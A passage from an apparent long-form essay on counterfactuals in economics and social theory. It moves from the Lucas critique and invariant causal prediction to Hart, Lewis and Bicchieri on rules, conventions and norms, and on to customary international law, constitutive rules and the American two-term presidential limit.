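| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The models designed to survive a change of policy were the less stable ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the Lucas critique. Estrella and Fuhrer do not conclude that Lucas's reasoning was wrong. A forward-looking model can fail because it misdescribes what people want or how they form expectations. The simpler of the two forward-looking models was very poor in any case, as its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation both before and after 1979.

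The backward-looking model's relative success is also hard to interpret. People may not revise their expectations as much as Lucas assumed, or the changes in policy may have been too small to matter. Even the evidence that policy changed was mixed. When Estrella and Fuhrer tested the equation for the Federal Reserve's behaviour, one test gave some evidence of a change in 1979 and another gave none. Failing to find a change in parameters also doesn't prove that they stayed the same, and parameters that were stable in the past could still change under a kind of policy nobody has tried. The published version, *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), reaches a similarly cautious conclusion about forward-looking models.

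In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) looked for drift in the parameters rather than sudden changes at particular dates. They estimated a larger model of the US economy in which the parameters can drift and people know this. They found strong evidence of drift, both in the parameters that describe monetary policy and in those that describe how firms and households set prices and wages.

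The second result matters more for the critique. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the pricing parameters moved with inflation, and concluded that this casts doubt on the widely used Calvo model, in which a firm has a fixed probability of being able to change its price in any period, however high inflation is. If firms change their prices more often when inflation is high, that probability is not a fixed feature of the economy, and a central bank that changes inflation will change it too. Economists who call a parameter structural are therefore hypothesizing that it would stay the same under certain changes, and they have to test that hypothesis.

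### Testing for invariance across settings

Statisticians have developed a more general way to look for relations that survive change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the direct causes of an outcome using data from several settings, such as different countries, periods or experiments. If the change of setting does not act directly on the outcome, the outcome's relation to the complete set of its direct causes should be the same in every setting. So they test every possible set of predictors for this property and keep only the variables that belong to all the sets that pass.

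For example, suppose that a farm's harvest is twice the amount of fertiliser plus a chance term, and that an imprecise scale shows the harvest plus another chance term. Measure everything as a deviation from its average, and let both chance terms have a variance of 1. Fertiliser use has a variance of 1 in the first region and 4 in the second. The best linear predictions of the harvest are then:

| Predictors | First region | Second region | Same relation? |
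|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error variance 5 | 0, error variance 17 | No |
| Fertiliser | 2 × fertiliser, error variance 1 | 2 × fertiliser, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Scale | 0.83 × scale | 0.94 × scale | No |
| Both | fertiliser + 0.5 × scale, error variance 0.5 | fertiliser + 0.5 × scale, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

Only fertiliser is in both sets that pass, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. An economist who wanted the most accurate prediction would also use the scale, although tampering with the scale would not change the harvest.

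The method guarantees a limit on false discoveries. If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a set that should pass, the true set of direct causes has at least a 95% chance of passing. Whenever it passes, every variable that belongs to all the passing sets must be a direct cause. In simulations of 100 scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that their method kept the rate of false discoveries to about 5% or less, while every other method they tried had rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. However, their method often misses real causes. It was the best method for finding exactly the right set in only 23 scenarios, while a rival was best in 54.

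If fertiliser use had varied equally in both regions, every set of predictors would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have identified no causes. The method can also miss causes that cancel out. Peters and colleagues construct a case in which fixing either of two offsetting causes at its average leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, so the method finds neither.

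The problem is worse if the change of setting directly affects the outcome, for instance because farmers in the second region also use better seed. Usually no set of variables then passes the test and the method again identifies nothing, but a wrong set can pass by mistake. Unmeasured causes create a similar risk. Under some further assumptions, the selected variables will still be causes of the outcome, but perhaps only indirect ones.

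The test can also detect failures only under the kinds of policy that the data cover. In the Phillips curve example, if people expected 2% inflation in every period studied, the line 6 − 0.5 × inflation would pass, however many periods there were. It would fail only once the data included a period in which people expected a different rate. The equation with expected inflation would pass even then, but it could still fail under a kind of policy that the data didn't cover.

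In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) extended the method to data ordered in time, so that researchers need not know when the setting changed. They applied it to the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017. Of nine possible causes, the Swiss National Bank's holdings of foreign currency and Switzerland's GDP had the strongest support.

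They offer this only as an illustration. They had adjusted the GDP figures using the exchange rate, so part of the connection may come from that adjustment. They also had to assume that the bank influenced the exchange rate only through the variables they had included. But from 2011 to 2015, the bank publicly promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Such a promise can affect the exchange rate by changing what traders expect, before the bank buys any currency. Lucas worried about this kind of influence, which here would act directly on the exchange rate.

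### Causation without invariance

In *Causality, Invariance, and Policy*, Cartwright argues that we should distinguish whether a relation is causal from whether it survives changes, although the method of Peters and colleagues might suggest that these are the same. She discusses a study of elderly Americans in which economists asked whether low social status causes poor health. They tested whether status and health were correlated when other possible causes were held fixed, and then whether the correlation was the same in different periods. Cartwright thinks that only the first test was about causation, and that the second was a weak test of whether the relation would last long enough to be useful for policy.

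Economists have known since John Stuart Mill that a causal relation may not last. Mill admitted that giving women positions of authority might well have bad results in the society of his day, but he thought this would probably change if women had the education and opportunities to develop their abilities. If he was right, women's authority could have caused bad results at the time, yet a reform of education would have ended that relation.

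Conversely, a relation can survive a change without being causal. If the air pressure changes, barometer readings will still be correlated with the weather, although neither affects the other. Woodward would exclude this case because a change in air pressure is not, in his sense, an intervention on the barometer. Cartwright replies that real policies are seldom so precise, and that they usually change several things at once, often including how those things affect one another. An official therefore needs to know whether a relation would survive the policy she is considering. If it would, she can use it to predict the result even if it is not causal.

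Cartwright concludes that neither causation nor invariance helps much in predicting the effects of policies. This seems too pessimistic. She is right that knowing a cause does not guarantee that its effect will stay the same. But someone who knows why the barometer and the weather agree can tell that they will still agree if the air pressure changes, but not if somebody bends the needle. Someone who knows only that they have always agreed cannot tell these cases apart. Similarly, an economist who knows that unexpected inflation reduces unemployment by misleading firms has reason to doubt that it would still do so once the government had announced its plans.

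## Telling a social rule from a habit

The Phillips curve shifted when people changed their expectations. Some social practices depend on expectations by their nature. French drivers keep to the right because they expect other drivers to, and they would stop if they expected others to keep to the left. But most people would go on brushing their teeth whatever they expected of their neighbours. An observer who only recorded behaviour would find both practices equally regular, so to tell the rule from the habit, we have to ask what people would do and say in situations that may never arise.

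### Hats in church

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with its rule that men take off their hats in church. If someone stays at home on a Saturday, the others have no complaint. If a man keeps his hat on in church, they criticise him and think they have good reason to, because he broke the rule. At least some of them also treat the rule as a standard for everyone, including themselves. Hart thought that an observer who ignores this attitude will misdescribe the group's behaviour. Such an observer would see a red traffic light only as a sign that cars will probably stop, and would miss that drivers treat it as a reason to stop.

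Suppose that no man in the group has ever kept his hat on in church. Nobody has had occasion to criticise anyone, so the record of what happened is compatible with a mere habit. But if the group has a rule, some further claims are true:

- Had a man kept his hat on, others would have criticised him.
- Had he asked why, they would have cited the rule and thought that this was a sufficient answer.
- Had one of the critics forgotten his own hat, he would have accepted the same criticism or offered an excuse.

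None of this follows from the fact that every man takes off his hat.

Ronald Dworkin objected in 1972 that people can accept a standard without caring whether others do. A vegetarian may say that everyone has a duty not to kill animals for food, though she knows that her society has no such rule. Many people who agree that lying is wrong would still think so if others changed their minds. In a posthumous postscript published in 1994, Hart conceded that his account fits only conventional rules, where the group's general conformity is part of each member's reason for accepting the rule. He contrasted these with a shared morality, in which people have the same reasons but hold them independently. So Hart's original test separates rules from habits, but to separate a social rule from a moral one we also have to ask whether people would still have their reasons for accepting it if everyone else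 stopped conforming.

### Conventions

David Lewis gave the standard definition of a convention in 1969. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reproduces it in a note to *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her book on social norms. Slightly simplified, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention in a population if:

1. nearly all members of the population follow R;
2. nearly all of them expect the others to follow it;
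3. their preferences about who does what are much the same;
4. on condition that nearly all follow R, they prefer each further person to follow it too;
5. there is an alternative R′, incompatible with R, which they would prefer each further person to follow on condition that nearly all followed R′ instead.

All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that others know it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Philosophers use the word "convention" in many ways, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most agree that conventions are "up to us" and that neither human nor non-human nature settles them.

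The definition excludes Bicchieri's example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. People there wear coats and expect one another to, but someone who found that her neighbours had stopped would still wear hers, because she would be cold without it.

Swedish drivers show how a convention differs from a habit. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters wanted to keep driving on the left. The government moved traffic to the right anyway on 3 September 1967, and from that morning even those who had voted against the change had a strong reason to comply, because they expected everyone else to. The old convention could have survived almost any change in how much people liked it, as long as they still expected each other to follow it.

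This suggests that we can recognise social rules in nearly the opposite way from laws of nature, which are supposed to stand out by the changes they would survive. We often identify a social rule by the changes that would end it. Someone who would wear a skullcap even if he expected nobody else to, because he regards it as part of his compact with God, is not following a convention, however many people around him wear one.

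We have to ask what you would do if you expected others to act differently, not what you would do if they actually did, because if all the other drivers secretly decided to switch sides tomorrow, you would still set out on the usual side. We also have to hold preferences fixed. Lewis, in *Convention: Reply to Jamieson*, warned against confusing conditional preferences with conditionals about preferences. A driver may now prefer to keep left on condition that others do. This is different from saying that if others kept left, she would come to prefer it, perhaps because she would have grown up doing it. The second claim could also be true of a habit.

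Some conventions withstand more doubt than others. Suppose a hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1 to him, or help to hunt a stag, which is worth 2 to him if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone deserts. With one partner, whose probability of taking part is p, the stag is at least as good a choice if

> 2p ≥ 1, so p ≥ 0.5.

With nine partners who decide independently, he needs

> 2p⁹ ≥ 1, so p ≥ 0.93 approximately.

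A pair of hunters can therefore keep up the practice even if they seriously doubt each other, while a party of ten will break up over small doubts. Bicchieri suggests that in such cases hunters may start to punish deserters, and that the convention may then become a social norm.

### Social norms

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know about and prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation also includes a belief that others may reward or punish them.

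On this account, whether a norm exists depends on what people would prefer if they had certain expectations. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, because nobody currently expects others to. It can also affect behaviour without anyone visibly complying. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report that the starving Ik of Uganda mended their leaking roofs at night. If a neighbour had seen the work and helped, they would have owed him a favour. Later anthropologists disputed much of what Turnbull wrote about the Ik, but the example shows how a rule about returning favours could explain why people avoid receiving them.

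Norms typically apply where self-interest favors breaking them. Suppose two strangers each choose whether to cooperate. They earn $3 each if both do and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $4. Someone who cares only about the money will refuse, since refusing earns her $4 instead of $3 if her partner cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if her partner refuses. Now suppose there is a norm of cooperation, and the guilt or disapproval from letting down a cooperative partner would be as bad for her as losing $2. If she expects her partner to cooperate, she now does better by cooperating, because refusing would be worth only $2 to her. But if nobody thought she ought to cooperate, refusing would again be worth $4. And if she expected her partner to refuse, she would refuse too. Her cooperation thus depends both on what she expects her partner to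 do and on what she expects people to think she ought to do, whereas a driver who wants to avoid a crash needs only to consider what other drivers will do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically kept in place by social sanctions and pressure, but Bicchieri thinks punishment is not always needed. People leave tips at roadside diners they will never visit again, where nobody could punish them for not tipping. Some of them tip because they accept that the waiter's expectation is reasonable. So we should distinguish supposing that nobody would punish a person for stopping from supposing that nobody thought she ought to continue.

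A norm may persist even when almost everyone dislikes it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes groups whose members each privately reject a rule but take the others' compliance as a sign of approval. Such a norm would survive if any one member changed their mind. It might not survive if everyone learned what the others thought, but Bicchieri adds that people would also have to trust one another to change their behavior and not to punish those who did.

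The end of footbinding in China may be an example. The practice lasted for centuries, and in many places a family that did not bind a daughter's feet could hardly hope to find her a husband, yet it ended quickly. When Sidney Gamble surveyed a rural district in northern China, he found bound feet among about 99 per cent of the women born before 1890 and none of those born after 1919. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie attributed this speed partly to associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, each could expect its daughters to marry without binding their feet.

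Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it died out when factory goods made the work unprofitable. If they are right, a family had a reason to bind its daughters' feet whatever other families did. The practice would then have been closer to a shared habit, and promises alone would not have ended it while the handwork still paid. We cannot tell which account is correct from how long the practice lasted or how fast it ended. We would need to compare places where the associations arrived before the factories with places where they arrived after.

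### Questions that separate the four

The definitions imply different answers to questions about what a person would do. The answers below assume that the person has no other kind of reason to continue.

| Question | Shared habit | Convention | Social norm | Moral requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Wearing a coat in winter | Driving on the right | Returning a favour | Not killing people |
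| Would you still do it if you believed others had stopped? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Would you still do it if others did, but nobody thought you ought to? | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Would you still do it if it no longer served any purpose of your own? | No | No | Often yes | Yes |
| Could others fairly criticise you for stopping? | No | Only if it harmed them | Yes | Yes |

No single question separates all four. For example, someone who would carry on regardless of what others did or thought could be acting from habit or from conscience. The third question separates these cases, because the person with the coat would leave it at home on a warm day, while a moral person does not start killing when it becomes convenient.

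The same practice can fall into different categories for different people. In Bicchieri's example, informal dress on Fridays is optional for office staff, while members of a Los Angeles gang may punish anyone who breaks their dress code. Driving on the right is a convention, but it also has some features of a social norm, because people blame drivers who ignore it for endangering others.

The column for moral requirements is the least reliable prediction of behaviour. Bicchieri suggests in a note that a person who has to live among people who murder every day may resist at first, then fight back, and eventually kill without remorse. She refers to the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers. For many people, then, whether they would obey even the rule against killing depends on what others do. The rule is still a moral requirement for them because they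 think killing would be wrong even if everyone did it.

When others stop following a social norm, people no longer have a reason to follow it themselves. A moral requirement still gives them a reason, though they may no longer be willing to comply. Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few would accept a similar excuse from a soldier who said he had killed prisoners because all his fellow soldiers did.

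People may also be wrong about their own motives. Someone who tells the truth out of habit may never have considered whether he would do so among liars. If he thinks about it, he may discover that his honesty was always conditional on other people's. His answer is still only a guess, so it is better to change people's expectations and see what they do.

### Changing what people expect

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) did this in *Do the right thing* with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. They shifted participants' expectations of what other dictators would do, and of what other dictators would think right, toward either fairness or selfishness. The important cases were those in which the two expectations conflicted, as they do in a country where everyone condemns bribery but nearly everyone pays bribes.

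In these cases, what participants expected others to do significantly predicted their own choices. Once Bicchieri and Xiao took this into account, what participants expected others to approve of had no significant further effect.

The first finding fits Bicchieri's definition of a norm well. If people follow a norm of fairness only if others do, then news that others are selfish should be enough to undermine it, even if everyone still praises fairness. But her definition also implies that people should give less if they believe that others are fair but see no obligation to be, and the experiment did not confirm this. Perhaps sharing in this game is closer to imitation than to a norm in her sense. Or perhaps participants who heard that others had shared found it hard to believe that those people saw nothing wrong with keeping everything. The effect may also be real but too small to reach statistical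 significance. The experiment therefore supports the first condition more than the second.

### If the teacher allowed it

From the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel, along with Larry Nucci and others, studied a different kind of dependence. They told children about someone breaking a rule, for instance by hitting another child or talking in class without permission, and asked whether this would be all right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it. Children tended to say that talking would then be acceptable but hitting would still be wrong. They also tended to regard hitting as more serious and as wrong in other places, and they justified the rule against it by pointing to the harm. Researchers have found this pattern in children as young as three and a half and in many countries.

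The question is well chosen because it is about whether an act would be wrong, not whether the child would do it. Many psychologists concluded that people treat rules about harm, justice and rights as independent of authority, and other rules as dependent on it.

Later studies challenged the claim that people judge an act wrong regardless of authority only when it causes harm. In the 1990s, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that poorer participants in Brazil and the United States condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag as a serious moral wrong, even when it happened in private and hurt nobody. Shaun Nichols found that American children judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be wrong regardless of authority, and concluded that strong feelings, as well as harm, produce this response. However, Royzman and colleagues (2011) report an earlier study, of spitting at the dinner table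 and incest between siblings, in which concern about harm, broadly understood, predicted such judgements better than disgust and similar feelings did. People may believe that an act harms someone even when researchers consider it harmless.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, challenged the first half. They noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things children do in a schoolyard, such as pulling hair, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each of them one of nine pairs of scenarios, so that about 180 people on average judged each pair. In six pairs, an authority had forbidden the act in one version and had allowed it, or at least not forbidden it, in the other. The percentages who said that the act was "OK" were:

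| Act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues concluded that many people do make the wrongness of harmful acts depend on authority. The two pairs about distance also showed differences. Far more participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor when it was set three hundred years ago than when it was set in 2004, and 11 per cent said slavery was acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome, while 7 per cent said so of the American South.

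The results refute the claim that permission never matters when somebody gets hurt. But in four of the six cases, most participants thought the act was wrong even when nobody had prohibited it. And since Kelly and colleagues included no ordinary breaches of convention, such as talking in class, we can't tell whether permission matters as much for harmful acts as it does for those.

Changing the permission can also change other things that affect people's verdicts, whereas an intervention in Woodward's sense could affect them only through the permission. When the Pentagon forbids abuse in training, the sergeant who carries on is disobeying a direct order, which many people think is wrong in itself. When the Pentagon allows it, readers may assume that the recruits knew what they were volunteering for. The 49-point difference in the commando case could come from the permission, the disobedience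 or the assumed consent. A better test would vary the permission while stating in both versions whether the recruits had consented.

Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza ran a modified version of the study in which they also asked people to explain their answers. They concluded in 2009 that people treat harm as wrong regardless of authority when they think it involves an injustice or violates someone's rights. On this view, a participant who accepts the commando training has decided that it wrongs nobody. Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*, stressing that the original study was directed at a cluster of claims often attributed to Turiel. The two sides are closer than they seem, since the revised claim is about injustice rather than harm as such. The revised claim is also harder to test, because we need to find out whether someone sees an injustice without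 relying on her verdict about the permission.

Daniel Fessler and colleagues later asked the questions in five small-scale societies and two large ones. They reported in 2015 that adults judged wrongs less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of them. Piazza and Sousa replied that moral judgements are not parochial in this way when they concern injustice. In any case, a milder verdict is weaker evidence than a reversed one, because someone can think a distant theft is less bad than one next door and still think both are wrong.

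### When a practice becomes law

International courts face the same problem when they decide whether states are following a rule or merely doing what is usual. There is no world legislature, and much of international law is custom, which the statute of the International Court of Justice describes as "a general practice accepted as law".

In 1969 the court decided the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted every point on the boundary to be equally far from the nearest coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have left Germany with a small share. A 1958 treaty contained this rule, but Germany had not ratified it. The other two countries therefore argued that the rule had become custom, and cited about fifteen boundaries that states had drawn this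 way.

The court rejected the argument. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the treaty, so they had presumably been applying it. The court saw no evidence that the rest had felt obliged to use the method. It said that frequent or even habitual conduct does not establish a legal rule unless states act in the belief that the law requires it. It noted that states observe many rules of ceremony almost without exception, but only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

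We can restate the court's reasoning as the claim that, even if states had believed customary law left them free to choose, many would probably have drawn the same lines, because the treaty required it or the method was convenient. Their conduct was therefore no evidence that they believed customary law bound them. This test is useful but incomplete, since a state may accept a legal duty and also have an independent interest in doing what it requires. For example, a state may respect foreign ambassadors partly to protect its own and still believe that the law requires it to.

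The International Law Commission, a body of experts within the United Nations, adopted sixteen conclusions on identifying customary international law in 2018. It kept the two requirements of general practice and acceptance as law, said that each needs its own evidence, and distinguished practice accepted as law from "mere usage or habit". As evidence of acceptance it listed public statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence and the decisions of national courts, among other things. A state's failure to object may also count, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. These conditions matter because silence is evidence of acceptance only if the state would have protested had it thought the practice unlawful.

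The court had looked for similar evidence in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986. It did not require perfect compliance with a customary rule, as long as states generally treated departures from it as breaches. It added that a state confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within it, whether or not the exception applies. Hart's churchgoer likewise confirms the rule about hats if he explains that he kept his on because of a head wound. Nobody needs an excuse for missing the cinema, because going is only a habit.

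## How institutional rules support counterfactuals

A rule of customary law can survive a state breaking it, unlike a law of nature, which can have no exceptions. If a single body outran light, "nothing outruns light" would not be a law. So when we ask whether an institutional rule would still have "held" had things been different, we could be asking whether it would still have been in force, meaning valid in the legal system, office or game it belongs to, or whether people would still have complied with it.

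Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, describe North American highways with an official limit of 65 mph, where many people drive at up to 75 and it would be pointless for the police to fine everyone slightly over. If a driver there had gone at 67, she would have broken the limit but probably would not have been fined. Their other example is a French law of about 1800 that forbade women to wear trousers. Politicians proposed repealing it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. Compliance can also outlast a rule. If a parliament repealed its traffic code by mistake, drivers would keep to their usual side the next morning, because each would expect the others to.

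Whether a rule is in force does depend on how people behave in general. Hart held that a legal system exists only if people obey most of its rules and its officials share a way of recognising which rules are valid. If American officials stopped consulting the constitution, its rules would no longer be in force, even though nobody had repealed them. For social norms, *Institutions and their strength* (Hindriks 2021) proposes a different condition, that enough people expect others to believe in the rule. A norm can meet this condition even if everyone privately rejects it and many people break it, as when a street is full of litter that people know they are not supposed to drop.

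### A candidate aged 34

The US constitution requires a president to be at least 35 years old. So if a certain candidate had been 34, she would have been ineligible. The reasoning has two steps:

1. Had she been 34, the age rule would still have been in force.
2. Under that rule, nobody aged 34 is eligible.

A constitution's minimum age for candidates would plausibly stay the same if one candidate had been born on a different date, because that date has no influence on the constitution. The rule would not stay the same if, for example, the country had lowered the minimum age to 30.

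The conclusion concerns only the candidate's legal status, not what anyone would have done about it. Election officials might have kept her name off the ballot, or a court might have ordered them to. But they might also have overlooked or ignored her age. In 1806 Henry Clay took his seat in the U.S. Senate at 29, apparently without objection, even though the Constitution's minimum age of 30 made him ineligible.

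The constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Every president so far has also been at least 42, Theodore Roosevelt's age when he took office in 1901, but this is an accident. William Jennings Bryan was 36 when he lost the election of 1896. Had he won, he would have become president at 36, and nobody could have challenged him on the grounds of his age. But if he had been born two years later and won, he would have been 34 on inauguration day, and so ineligible to take office. We could not discover from the ages of past presidents alone whether the constitution's minimum is 35 or 42, because every president has met both.

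### Rules that create what they regulate

Without rules about who may hold an office, nobody could be ineligible for it. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes regulative rules, which govern something people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which make a new kind of activity possible. In *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018), a special issue of the journal *Argumenta*, he gives the American rule of driving on the right as an example of a regulative rule, because people could drive without it. Without the rules of chess, however, people could push pieces of wood around a board but couldn't play chess. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight.

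Rules of the form "X counts as Y" can build on one another. Saying certain words counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married. If the couple had said the same words in a play, they would not have made a promise, and so would not have married. Searle regards the US constitution as a system of constitutive rules with some regulative ones, such as the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

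This helps explain why counterfactuals about status are often so secure. A struck match lights through a causal process, which damp can interrupt. No such process is needed to make a 34-year-old ineligible, so once we know her age and that the rule is in force, we do not have to worry about interference.

Rules can support counterfactuals about a status without settling what people make of it. The introduction to the *Argumenta* issue recounts a story by the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer about a community where a priest enacts chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. They believe that if white mates black, the crops will flourish. The priest follows all our rules for moving the pieces, so if he had made a queen move that gives checkmate in our game, it would have been checkmate in the ritual too. But nobody would have won, because the community does not think of chess as a game.

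Morin, in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, argues that constitutive rules are not a separate kind of rule. We can rewrite the rule of the road so that driving on the left counts as an offence, and we can rewrite the rules of chess as instructions for moving pieces. Just as nobody could castle without the rules of chess, nobody could commit the offence of driving on the left without a traffic code. Morin concludes that the difference lies in how we describe actions, since some descriptions mention a rule and others do not. He adds that a rule's form does not give it any effect on society. If he decides that a key on his keyboard counts as "Jacqueline", his rule has the right form, but it has no such effect unless other people adopt it.

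Morin argues that it is hard to say which rules are essential to a practice, even if chess would not be chess without some of its rules. The queen and the bishop were later additions to the game. French jurists once believed that the kingdom would collapse without the law that kept women from the throne, although the kingdom had existed for centuries before anyone applied such a rule.

Hindriks and Guala argue that we can derive constitutive rules from regulative ones by introducing new terms. For example, take the rule that officials must not install anyone under 35 as president. With the word "ineligible", we can split it into two rules: a person under 35 counts as ineligible, and officials must not install an ineligible person as president. The new word is convenient, especially if there are several ways of being ineligible, but the officials' duties are the same as before. Searle rejects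 this kind of reduction.

The dispute makes little difference to the counterfactuals. If the reduction succeeds, "she would have been ineligible" means roughly that officials would have had a duty not to install her. That is still a claim about what they ought to have done, and they might have installed her anyway.

### Fines that nobody pays

Conduct under a rule can depend on events that never happen. Suppose someone would gain 5 from a theft, but the fine is 16 and she thinks she has an even chance of being caught. Her expected fine is 8, so she would expect to lose 3 on balance and does not steal. If everyone is in the same position, the prospect of a fine prevents all thefts, so nobody is ever fined.

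If a fine deters all theft in a town, an observer who recorded only what happened could not distinguish it from a town where people were too honest to steal, or where nobody owned anything worth taking. To tell the first town from the others, we have to ask what people would have done without the fine. Hédoin (2018), in *Institutions, rule-following and conditional reasoning*, argues more generally that what an institution is, and whether it lasts, depends on how people reason about situations that never arise. He uses this to argue against behaviourism, roughly the view that social scientists can confine themselves to observable behaviour, because the role of such reasoning does not show directly in what people do.

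The potential thief's belief about the fine deters her, and that belief could be false. Suppose the town secretly dismisses its police. She would no longer be fined for stealing, but she still believes she would be, and nobody finds out because nobody steals. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs agree with everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. So an institution can depend on counterfactual reasoning, as Hédoin says, without the counterfactuals being true. Such an institution is fragile, however, since a single theft might reveal that there are no police.

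Even if the police are still there, someone has to be willing to impose the fine. Suppose prosecuting a thief would cost the town 2 and bring it nothing. The arrangement in which nobody steals and the town plans to prosecute any thief is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own plan while the others kept theirs. A thief would lose 3, and the town would save nothing by planning to be lenient, because nobody steals. But if someone did steal, the town would do better to let her go.

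In *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, Binmore (2015) argues that Nash equilibrium is the equilibrium concept best suited to a theory of institutions. But it does not by itself guarantee that officials would carry out their threats, and a potential thief who considers whether the town would really punish him may decide to steal. Game theorists therefore often add a requirement, due to Reinhard Selten, that each person's plan would also be the best one in situations that never arise.

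Hindriks and Guala think that an institution is a rule "in equilibrium", one that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. They illustrate this with a simple form of property. Ann and Bob can each use a piece of land or leave it alone, with the following payoffs, Ann's first:

| | Bob uses it | Bob leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses it | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Ann leaves it | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

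If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. If each instead uses it only when they arrive first, neither can gain by deviating. The first to arrive would get 1 instead of 2 by not using the land, and the other would get 0 instead of 1 by using it. If each arrives first half the time, both get 1.5 on average.

Suppose that Ann always happens to arrive first, so she always uses the land and Bob never does. They would behave in exactly the same way if they followed the rule that the land is Ann's whoever arrives first, which is also an equilibrium. The two rules differ only in what would have happened if Bob had arrived first. So someone who knows the payoffs and has a complete record of what Ann and Bob did still cannot tell which rule they follow.

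### The American two-term limit

For nearly a century and a half, American presidents served no more than two terms even though no law prevented them from serving more. George Washington retired in 1797 after two terms, mainly because he was tired of public life. If he had run again, he would have been eligible and would almost certainly have won. Thomas Jefferson declined a third term on principle, arguing that unless the constitution or practice set some limit, presidents would in effect serve for life.

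Later presidents followed their example, but not all willingly. In 1875, when many people suspected Ulysses Grant of wanting a third term, the House of Representatives resolved by a large majority that departing from the custom would be unwise and unpatriotic. Grant sought the Republican nomination in 1880 anyway, a little over three years after leaving office, and lost after 36 ballots. Theodore Roosevelt, who had served most of William McKinley's second term and then one of his own, ran again in 1912 and came second.

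In 1940, with Europe at war, Franklin Roosevelt won a third term, and in 1944 he won a fourth. His opponents appealed to the custom, but they had no legal grounds for challenging his election. Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, and enough states had ratified it by 1951. Under the amendment, nobody can win the presidency at more than two elections, or at more than one after serving over two years of someone else's term. (It exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it.)

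The relevant supposition is that a president who had already won two elections stood for a third term. What would have followed depends on the period:

| Period | Would he have been eligible? | Would many have objected on principle? | Would he have won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | Yes | Perhaps some | Almost certainly |
| 1808 to 1936 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 1940 | Yes | Yes, and many did | Yes, Roosevelt won |
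| Since 1951 | No | Yes | Probably not |

The objections to Grant are good evidence that the custom had become a social norm by the 1870s, but not that it would have kept a popular president from winning. Grant's second term had been full of scandals, and Theodore Roosevelt's defeat is also weak evidence because his candidacy split his party. Franklin Roosevelt's victory showed that the custom was not robust enough to stop a popular president who wanted to stay on during a crisis. But many Americans still accepted the norm after he broke it, which is partly why they made it law.

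Under the Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, Dwight Eisenhower would have been ineligible if he had run for a third term in 1960. We can't infer from the amendment's text that election officials and courts would have stopped him, though they very likely would have, given how they treat the rest of the Constitution.

Sometimes even a person's legal status under a rule is disputed. The Twenty-Second Amendment limits how often someone can be elected president, so lawyers disagree about whether a former two-term president could become vice-president and then succeed to the presidency. We cannot say with confidence whether a former two-term president would have been eligible if he had tried this, although everyone agrees that the amendment is in force.

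### How much difference a rule makes

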